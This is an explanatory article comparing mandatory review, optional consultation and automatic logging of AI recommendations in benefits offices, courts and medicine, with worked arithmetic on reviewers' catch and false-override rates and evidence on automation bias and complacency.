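# Human roles in AI decision support: mandatory review, optional consultation and automatic logging

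## The three arrangements and the terms needed to compare them

In AI decision support, an AI system recommends a decision for which a person stays responsible. The recommendation may be a score, a label or a proposed action, and the person who receives it may be a doctor, a judge or a caseworker in a benefits office. Whoever installs the system must choose what that person does with the recommendation. Under mandatory review, the person must look at the recommendation and accept or change it before the decision takes effect. Under optional consultation, the person may open the recommendation or decide without it. Under automatic logging, the system records the recommendation and the final decision, whether or not the person saw or used the recommendation.

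Benefits offices are a convenient example because many are now buying these systems. US states that make too many payment errors in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, face financial penalties. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that these states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for mistakes. A Michigan official told state senators that his agency's tool had made 17,500 case reads in three months, all before payments went out, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

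### One claim, handled three ways

Suppose a woman applies for food assistance and her bank statement shows a deposit of $2,400. An AI system classifies the deposit as wages, places her above the income limit and recommends refusing the claim. The money was a one-off insurance payment for a wrecked car. The programme's rules do not count such payments as income, so she is entitled to the benefit.

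Under mandatory review, the claim arrives on a caseworker's screen with the word "refuse" and a line about income. The caseworker is the reviewer, and no letter goes out until he clicks to accept or change that recommendation. If he opens the bank statement, he will probably see the insurer's name and grant the claim, but if he reads only the line about income, he will refuse it. The file will show that a human checked in either case.

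Under optional consultation, the caseworker starts with the documents and can press a button to see the AI's recommendation. If he spots the insurer's name, he grants the claim and never learns that the AI disagreed. If he cannot tell what the deposit is, he may press the button and see the wrong advice just when he is least sure of his own judgment.

With automatic logging alone, the caseworker has no duty to consider the AI's recommendation. He decides the claim, and the system stores the recommendation, "refuse", next to his decision. If he never sees the recommendation, it cannot help or mislead him on this claim. The office can later use the log to find claims where the AI and the caseworker disagreed.

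Official assurances about real systems often fit all three arrangements. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a US Department of Veterans Affairs official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports a similar assurance from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions about a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. Neither statement specifies whether the employee must look at the AI's output before deciding. The British department has been more specific about a separate tool, which matches the illness on a sickness-benefit application to a standard list, and what it describes is close to mandatory review. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, the agent's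 screen lists checking the matched code as a task, and the department trains staff not to accept the result without checking it.

### Seeing, responding and recording

The labels are easier to compare when broken into three yes-or-no questions: must the person see the recommendation, must the person respond to it, and does the system record it? These give eight combinations, but two are impossible because nobody can respond to a recommendation they have not seen. The table covers the other six, with one row for any arrangement that can run with or without a log. It also includes shadow mode, in which an AI system runs on real cases and records its output without showing it to the decision-maker.

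| Arrangement | Must the person see it? | Must the person respond? | Does the system record it? | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review with logging | Yes | Yes | Yes | The caseworker accepts or changes "refuse", and the system keeps both the recommendation and the decision |
| Mandatory review without logging | Yes | Yes | No | The caseworker does the same, but only the final decision stays on file |
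| Displayed score | Yes | No | Either | A risk score sits at the top of the claim, and the caseworker may ignore it |
| Optional consultation | No, but may | No | Either | The caseworker can press a button to open the recommendation |
| Shadow mode | No, and cannot | No | Yes | The system stores its recommendation out of the caseworker's sight |

American courts use displayed scores at bail hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula estimates an arrestee's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their own trial there, in which the judge received the recommendation in randomly selected hearings. In the other hearings, the formula still produced a recommendation but the judge did not receive it, which is close to shadow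 mode.

The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and in 30.1% of the cases where the judge did not. So judge and formula agreed about 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and showing it raised agreement by between five and six percentage points. Someone who saw only the 75% agreement in the first group might conclude that the judge was following the formula. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on AI in judicial decisions and likewise found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

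### How people go wrong with a recommendation

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. Overriding the recommendation to refuse is the correct outcome for the woman with the insurance payment, but it would have been an error if the AI had been right. The number of overrides is therefore not very informative until someone works out which recommendations were wrong.

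Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where the person acts on wrong advice, such as refusing the woman's claim because the AI wrongly recommended it. It also leads to errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as paying a claimant who hid a second job.

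Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one drug the patient should not receive. In some scenarios, software flagged that drug; in others, it missed the drug and raised a false alert about a safe one; in the rest, the students had no software. Students who got an alert had to either drop the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert.

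The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without software and in 77.8% with the faulty software. When a false alert named the safe drug, they left it out in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without software. They had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and instructed to check the system's built-in drug reference. These were students in a simulation, so the size of the effects may differ for practising doctors, but the same pattern has appeared with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong.

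Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been right. It builds up over a run of good recommendations, whereas automation bias concerns what a person does with a particular one. Workload makes complacency worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links it to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Researchers distinguish the two terms differently. Lyell and colleagues count a problem missed because no alert appeared as automation bias, while *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links missing advice to complacency and reserves "automation bias" for incorrect advice. Figures for automation bias from different studies may therefore cover different errors.

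People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which is ignoring or rejecting AI recommendations that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) pairs it with over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong ones. Seeing a system make a mistake can be enough to cause under-reliance. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection authority, describes forecasting experiments whose participants rejected an algorithm after seeing it err, even though human forecasts had up to twice its error rate. Under optional consultation, a caseworker can under-rely on the AI by not pressing the button. Parasuraman and Riley, two human-factors researchers, call this kind of neglect "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse".

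Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation and process control, where people supervised automatic systems long before benefits offices used AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

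### Two tests of effective oversight

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, describes effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is not a legal definition, and it does not specify what to compare the outcomes with. The two obvious candidates are the AI working alone and the person working alone.

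The person and the AI pass the AI-alone test if together they do better than the AI would by itself. If they do not, the office would get at least as many claims right without the person, though it may have other reasons to keep one. They pass the person-alone test if together they do at least as well as the person would without the AI. If they do worse, switching the AI off would improve the decisions.

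A pair often passes one test and fails the other because its accuracy falls between the person's and the AI's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 points, so they passed the person-alone test. They failed the AI-alone test by 4 points, since they would have scored higher by copying every answer. The researchers who ran that experiment also ran a bird-identification task with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%, which passes both tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

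The opposite split, in which people using the AI do better than the AI alone but worse than people alone, occurs when the AI is poor and people rely on it anyway. In Lyell and colleagues' faulty scenarios, the software alone would have missed every dangerous drug. Students who had the software missed 77.8%, while students without it missed 49.1%. When the software worked, it flagged every dangerous drug. Students overrode the correct alert in 8.3% of scenarios, so they did worse than the software alone but far better than they had unaided.

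The pair's overall performance then depends on how often the software fails. If *w* is the share of scenarios in which it fails, the students with software miss the dangerous drug at a rate of 8.3% × (1 − *w*) + 77.8% × *w*. The software alone misses it at rate *w*, and the students alone at 49.1%. The pair beats the software only if *w* is above roughly 27%, and does no worse than the unaided students only if *w* is below roughly 59%. This rough calculation leaves out false alerts and assumes that the students' behaviour stays fixed, although real users would presumably grow warier of software that failed a third of the time.

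Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 published experiments, measuring differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is expressed in units of the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger of the two, but beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger.

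Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They found that people working with AI had a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a shortfall of 0.35 against whichever of the two performed better alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this update, with only small human audits. The shortfall is less certain than the gain because only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone.

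A pair can also pass both tests even if the AI contributes nothing. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the formula's recommendation was available. The formula alone was worse than the judge alone at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. On those two outcomes, the judge with the formula did better than the formula alone and about as well as the judge alone.

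Either test requires some way of knowing which decisions were right. Nobody learns whether an arrestee who had to post cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this by randomising which cases came with a recommendation to the judge. The number of arrestees who would have stayed out of trouble after a release on signature is unknown, but on average it is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. This gives the difference in error rate between the judge with and without the recommendation, but not either rate itself. For the formula alone, which decided no cases in the trial, they could only calculate a range. A benefits office has a similar problem, because it may never hear again from a claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal.

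### The running example

We can compare the arrangements using invented figures for a benefits office that must approve or reject 10,000 claims. The AI alone gets 95% of them right and makes 500 errors, while a caseworker alone gets 85% right and makes 1,500 errors. Some AI tools in use are less accurate than this. The British illness-matching tool is right 87% of the time, according to The Independent, and the version used from 2020 to 2024 was right 35% of the time.

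With these figures, the caseworker and the AI together pass both tests if they make fewer than 500 errors, and only the person-alone test if they make from 500 to 1,500. Because each claim has only two possible answers, changing a wrong recommendation always corrects it and changing a right one always creates an error. The example counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as one error each, although a family left without money for food would not see them as equal.

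The totals don't show how many cases both the AI and the caseworker would get wrong. Working without the AI, the caseworker might have decided all 500 of the AI's wrong cases correctly, or none of them. A human check could help much more if the caseworker would have decided them correctly.

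## Mandatory review: when a human check corrects an AI and when it adds errors

In the running example, a caseworker under mandatory review receives 500 wrong recommendations and 9,500 right ones, and his screen doesn't show which are which. The value of the check depends on how often he corrects a wrong recommendation and how often he replaces a right one with a wrong one.

### One review, step by step

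In the earlier example of the woman with the insurance payment, the caseworker receives her claim with the AI's recommendation to refuse it. The caseworker looks for evidence, compares it with the recommendation, and then accepts or changes the recommendation. The check can fail at any of these steps.

Some checks fail because of the information the caseworker is given. If his screen shows what the AI wrote about income but not the bank statement, he has nothing to check it against. The recommendation may also rest on faulty data, as happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A software fault there replaced some facts about families with zeros before the system calculated their risk scores.

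The caseworker may also stop searching early because he already has an answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists fixed their gaze on the images less often and for shorter periods.

A reviewer who finds the right document still has to compare it with the AI's recommendation. A $2,400 deposit looks more like wages to someone who has just read the word "wages" next to it. The reviewer may also see that the document and the recommendation conflict but be unable to tell which is right, for instance if the bank statement gives only a reference number.

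Finally, the reviewer has to act on what he has found. He may think the recommendation is wrong and accept it anyway, because changing it would mean writing a justification or finding a supervisor. If the recommendation is a dose or a sum of money, he may replace a wrong figure with another wrong figure.

### Accuracy after review

Two rates sum up how these steps turn out over many cases. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewer leaves *a* × (1 − *f*) of all cases correctly decided and adds (1 − *a*) × *c* by correcting mistakes:

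accuracy after review = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Without review, the accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore beats the AI alone if the mistakes it removes, (1 − *a*) × *c*, outnumber the mistakes it creates, *a* × *f*. Dividing both sides by *f* and by (1 − *a*) gives the break-even condition:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer sees 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. For review to reduce errors, the reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as to change a right one.

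Suppose the caseworker catches 40% of the wrong recommendations and changes 3% of the right ones. He corrects 200 of the 500 mistakes, leaving 300, and makes 285 of the 9,500 right recommendations wrong. The office makes 585 errors, 85 more than if it had followed the AI without review. If he changes only 1% of the right recommendations, he adds 95 errors and the total falls to 395. The table adds a sceptical caseworker, who objects often, and a reluctant one, who rarely objects.

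| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-override rate | Mistakes left standing | Mistakes created | Total errors | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 | 0 | 500 | – |
| Average | 40% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 41% |
| Careful | 40% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 68% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 5% | 100 | 475 | 575 | 46% |
| Reluctant | 10% | 0.2% | 450 | 19 | 469 | 72% |

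The sceptical caseworker corrects 400 of the AI's 500 mistakes but still leaves the office worse off than with no review. The reluctant caseworker corrects only 50 but improves slightly on the AI. The last column gives a quicker way to apply the condition, because when there are only two possible answers, review beats the AI alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

All four caseworkers easily pass the person-alone test, since a caseworker without the AI makes 1,500 errors. The AI-alone test is much harder, and passing it can take a lot of reviewing. The careful caseworker reads 10,000 claims to prevent 105 errors, or about one for every 95 claims read.

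A more accurate AI also makes the condition harder to meet. The careful caseworker's ratio of *c* to *f* is 40, which is enough when the AI is right 95% of the time. If the office buys a system that is right 99% of the time and he works the same way, he will create 99 mistakes for every 40 he corrects.

An office can choose to have only some types of recommendation reviewed, and the ratio a reviewer needs to reduce errors can differ sharply between types. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 of the 10,000 claims and is wrong about 200 of those refusals. It is right about 80% of the refusals, so the reviewer's ratio only has to exceed 4. It is right about 96.7% of the other 9,000 claims, so there the ratio has to exceed 29. The average caseworker in the table has a ratio of about 13, so his review reduces errors among the refusals but adds them among the payments. If he reviewed only the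 refusals, the office would make 444 errors, compared with 585 if he reviewed every claim.

These calculations treat *c* and *f* as fixed. In practice, a caseworker's catch rate may fall after months of good recommendations, and a warning that makes him more suspicious will probably raise both rates.

### When people simply agree more often

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people corrected an AI's errors and how often they introduced new ones when judging used-car prices. In the experiment, 240 adults in Germany and Austria decided whether each of 16 cars was reasonably priced or overpriced. They saw photographs, specifications, the asking price and an AI's verdict, and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right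 75% of the time.

When an AI is right 75% of the time, review improves accuracy only if *c*, the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers correct, is more than three times *f*, the share of right verdicts that they change. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict changed 43.8% of the wrong verdicts and 32.2% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. They followed the other 67.8% of the right verdicts, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%, which matches the accuracy that Mishra and colleagues measured.

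Another group also saw the AI's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with written reasons for each verdict. These participants followed 77.4% of the right verdicts but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong ones, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. Their accuracy was 66.9%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

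The richer display raised accuracy by five points but lowered the catch rate by eight. Both could happen because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones three to one, so participants gained more by leaving right verdicts alone than they lost by missing wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would call the new display a success, although anyone who received a wrong verdict was now less likely to have it corrected.

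The display was particularly misleading when it showed that the AI's verdict from a car's photographs matched its verdict from the specifications. The two verdicts matched for half of the cars and conflicted for the other half. Both came from the same model, and the researchers had kept the AI's accuracy at 75% in both halves, so a match was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. Participants treated it as evidence anyway, overriding 25.0% of the wrong verdicts when they could see the match, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Seeing a conflict made practically no difference. Participants overrode 46.7% of the wrong verdicts when they could see it and 46.2% when they could not.

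The participants were ordinary car buyers, and professional valuers might have done better. All of them saw AI advice, so the experiment cannot show whether they passed the person-alone test.

### What a wrong recommendation does to the reviewer

Medical researchers have measured catch rates by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards a 2023 mammography study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. For that study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers were simulating the product, and made the first ten suggestions correct,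 to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong, the second figure being their catch rate. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

If these rates held across the 40 test images, where the suggestions were right 70% of the time, the formula implies that the least experienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time, the middle group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Only the very experienced group would improve on the suggestions, by about one percentage point.

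Sánchez warns against applying the numbers to real screening, because the simulated AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. It is also hard to say how much of the drop came from the wrong suggestions, because the radiologists never read the 12 images without a suggestion.

In the eye-tracking experiment, as Sánchez describes it, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because they found most of these cancers on their own, the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the misses. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

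Experience seems to offer more protection when an AI raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because each group had so few readings and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still followed many wrong suggestions.

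Doctors who have studied the weaknesses of language models also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

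Physicians whose AI recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the average loss on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, so the trial is closer to optional consultation than to mandatory review, in which a reviewer would have to open every recommendation and be exposed to every planted error.

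Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so the physicians' unaided score is unknown. The 14 points are how much lower physicians scored with wrong advice than with error-free advice.

"Automation bias" may not be the best name for deferring to an AI's wrong advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some believed it came from an AI and others from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Sánchez takes this to suggest that the problem lies in how clinicians use advice from any source when they are unsure. On that view, reviewers in a benefits office would still defer to wrong recommendations if a senior caseworker made them instead of an AI.

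### Right recommendations that reviewers change

Reviewers who resist the AI can also lower accuracy. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student met a set of guidelines. In some rounds, both groups saw a GPT-4 label that was right 80% of the time, so the ratio of *c* to *f* had to exceed 4 for their review to improve on the AI's accuracy.

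The tutors were right 69.6% of the time without the AI and 70.3% with its label. The online participants went from 71.4% to 74.2%. Tutors corrected 34% of the wrong labels, and online participants corrected 24.5%. The formula implies that the tutors also changed about 21% of the right labels and the online participants about 13%. The tutors were less accurate with the AI than the online participants, despite correcting more of its mistakes, because they changed more of the labels that were right.

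The tutors were no better than the online participants at the task itself, so their training may have made them more confident without making them more accurate. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a paradox of expertise, but it tells us little about reviewers who are better than the AI.

In the same experiment, the items that the AI mislabelled were often hard for people too. When tutors saw no label, they judged only 48% of these items correctly, well below their average of about 70%.

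When the recommendation is a number, a reviewer also has to decide how much to change it. Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at the Swiss university ETH used short personal profiles to predict how strangers had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers told them that the two were equally accurate on average.

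Among students who delegated, 66% chose the model over the people when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the estimate. The students who could adjust also felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

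An organisation might still want reviewers, since people seem more willing to use a system they can correct. But it would be unwise to rely on reviewers to stop the worst mistakes. These students had little more than a short profile to work from, which probably made it hard to recognise a wildly wrong estimate.

### Information the AI lacks

The call screeners in Allegheny County, who decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation, had much more information. From August 2016, their screens showed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a very high risk that the child would be placed in care, the system also marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

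After staff discovered the fault that had put zeros into the data, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners had seen with the scores the model should have produced. Of all calls with the mandatory label, screeners had sent 66% for investigation, compared with only 57% of the calls that had the label by mistake.

Screeners did better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. This seems to have been good judgment, because social workers later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, which they discounted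 noticeably only in the highest-risk group.

The screeners could hear what the caller said and open the county's records, which still held the correct facts. They had learned to read those records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, as did having enough time to look. They are unsure what effect showing the score without an explanation had. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners not to open the records.

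The study was retrospective, so it could not test which of these conditions mattered. Its figures also don't fit directly into the formula, because a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what a working model would have produced, and a screener can have good reasons to close a call with a correct high score. The screeners still sent most of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation. Even so, these were trained staff handling real calls, whereas most of the experiments above used invented consequences.

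The bail trial in Dane County also studied real decisions, but it was randomised. Its formula scores risks using only an arrestee's age and criminal history, while the judge can also consider what comes out at the hearing. The recommendation was only a displayed score, but the same arithmetic applies to overrides. When the judge saw the recommendation and overrode it, about 70% of the overrides were releases on signature where the formula had recommended cash bail.

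Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone was too harsh. It recommended cash bail more often than the judge did for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The judge with the recommendation did better than the formula alone on missed court dates and new violent crime, so more than half of the judge's departures from the formula must have been right on those outcomes. This advantage came from the judge's own knowledge, because seeing the recommendation made little difference.

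Who gets which decision can change even when the error rate does not. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

In the benefits office, the insurer's name on the bank statement is the kind of information the AI missed. Suppose half of the AI's 500 mistakes are on claims where a document in the file settles the question. The careful caseworker catches 70% of those and 10% of the rest, which gives his catch rate of 40% and a total of 395 errors. Now suppose the office replaces the documents on his screen with a summary written by the AI. If he works just as carefully but catches only 10% of all the mistakes, and still wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations,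 the total rises to 545 errors, which is 45 more than the AI makes without him.

Access to information helps less if checking the recommendation takes as much work as making the decision. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with diagnosis. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it by looking. MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists had AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 with the standard two readings. Radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI support. Because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, the trial cannot show whether they added anything to the AI alone.

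A proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient is harder to check, because the doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, perhaps because they could not tell when to believe it. Neither trial tested this explanation, and the physicians using GPT-4 may also have written poor prompts. The model is now old, so its score of 92% is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

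A separate warning about each recommendation can also help a reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers set each light's colour by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

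Unlike the matching verdicts on used cars, a traffic light can help people tell good advice from bad if the other models do not make the same mistakes. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the light. A green light next to a wrong diagnosis could also make a physician less likely to notice the error.

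## How attention and skill change when checking becomes routine

The radiologists in the mammography experiment rated 50 images each. A caseworker in a benefits office makes the same kind of check thousands of times a year, and he may catch a much smaller share of the AI's errors in the sixth month than on the first day. This could happen for four reasons: the AI's errors may become rare, his trust may grow with each answer that looks right, a rising caseload may leave him less time per claim, and he may lose the skill of deciding claims without help. These causes have different remedies. For example, hiring more staff would give him more time but would not restore a lost skill.

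### Errors become rare

Suppose the 10,000 claims arrive every month and ten caseworkers share the reviewing. Each caseworker reviews 1,000 claims a month, or 50 per working day, and spends six minutes on each. The table shows how often a caseworker sees a wrong recommendation and how much review time it takes to catch one, assuming errors occur at random and the catch rate stays at 40%.

| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations per caseworker per month | Chance that a day's 50 claims contain none | Hours of checking per error caught |
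|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 61% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% | 250 |

With the most accurate AI, a caseworker whose attention never slips will correct one mistake every two and a half months. But he probably won't keep catching 40% of the mistakes, because he gets so little practice at recognising a wrong recommendation. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, if the better AI has eliminated the obvious ones.

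Psychologists measured a decline in monitoring long before benefits offices had AI. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how well people noticed these failures. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

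Among participants who monitored automation while doing other tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

People seem to have monitored the automation less well because it always behaved in the same way. The comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some of the constant automation was poor, so the result does not prove that good automation makes people careless.

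A benefits office resembles the harder version of the task, since caseworkers answer phones and write letters as well as review claims, and an AI's accuracy may stay much the same for months. But the participants had to notice a failure while several things were happening at once, whereas a caseworker receives one claim at a time and has to click before moving on, which he can do without opening the documents.

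*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found complacency among both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Trust grows with each answer that looks right

A caseworker learns how reliable the AI is mainly from his own reviews, and he counts every error he misses as a right answer. The careful caseworker catches 40% of wrong recommendations and changes 1% of right ones. In a month of 1,000 claims, he corrects 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly changes about 10 of the 950 right ones. He therefore believes the AI made about 30 mistakes and is right 97% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time.

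Suppose this makes him look less closely, and his catch rate falls to 10%. He corrects only 5 wrong recommendations and still changes about 10 right ones, so the AI appears to be right about 98.5% of the time, although it has not improved. Missing errors makes him trust the AI more, which leads him to miss more of them.

The loop can continue until he learns about his mistakes from another source, such as a successful appeal or a test claim the office planted. Neither he nor his manager can identify these mistakes from his overrides. If he overrides the AI less often than he did six months ago, the AI may have improved or he may have stopped checking.

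How much trust grows may also depend on the form of the advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When the system later gave wrong advice, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece about government policy and gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

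### Complacency or a sensible use of time

Checking a system less often may be reasonable when it is nearly always right. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the caseworker in the table spends 25 hours on checks for every error he catches. If claimants are waiting for a phone call, he might do more good by calling them.

This makes complacency hard to prove. A missed error is not enough evidence, because even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some. An experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would check, given the error rate, the harm from a missed error and the other work to be done, and then show that people check less often.

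The flight-simulator results partly support both interpretations. People monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that they were capable of it and that the other tasks took their attention. Participants whose automation changed in reliability had the same other tasks but detected more failures than those whose automation stayed constant. That could also be sensible, because someone who has seen the automation get worse has a reason to keep watching it. It is harder to explain in this way why participants whose automation was always poor detected fewer failures than those whose automation was poor only half the time, since they had more reason to check. Sensible allocation of attention probably explains some of the decline, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

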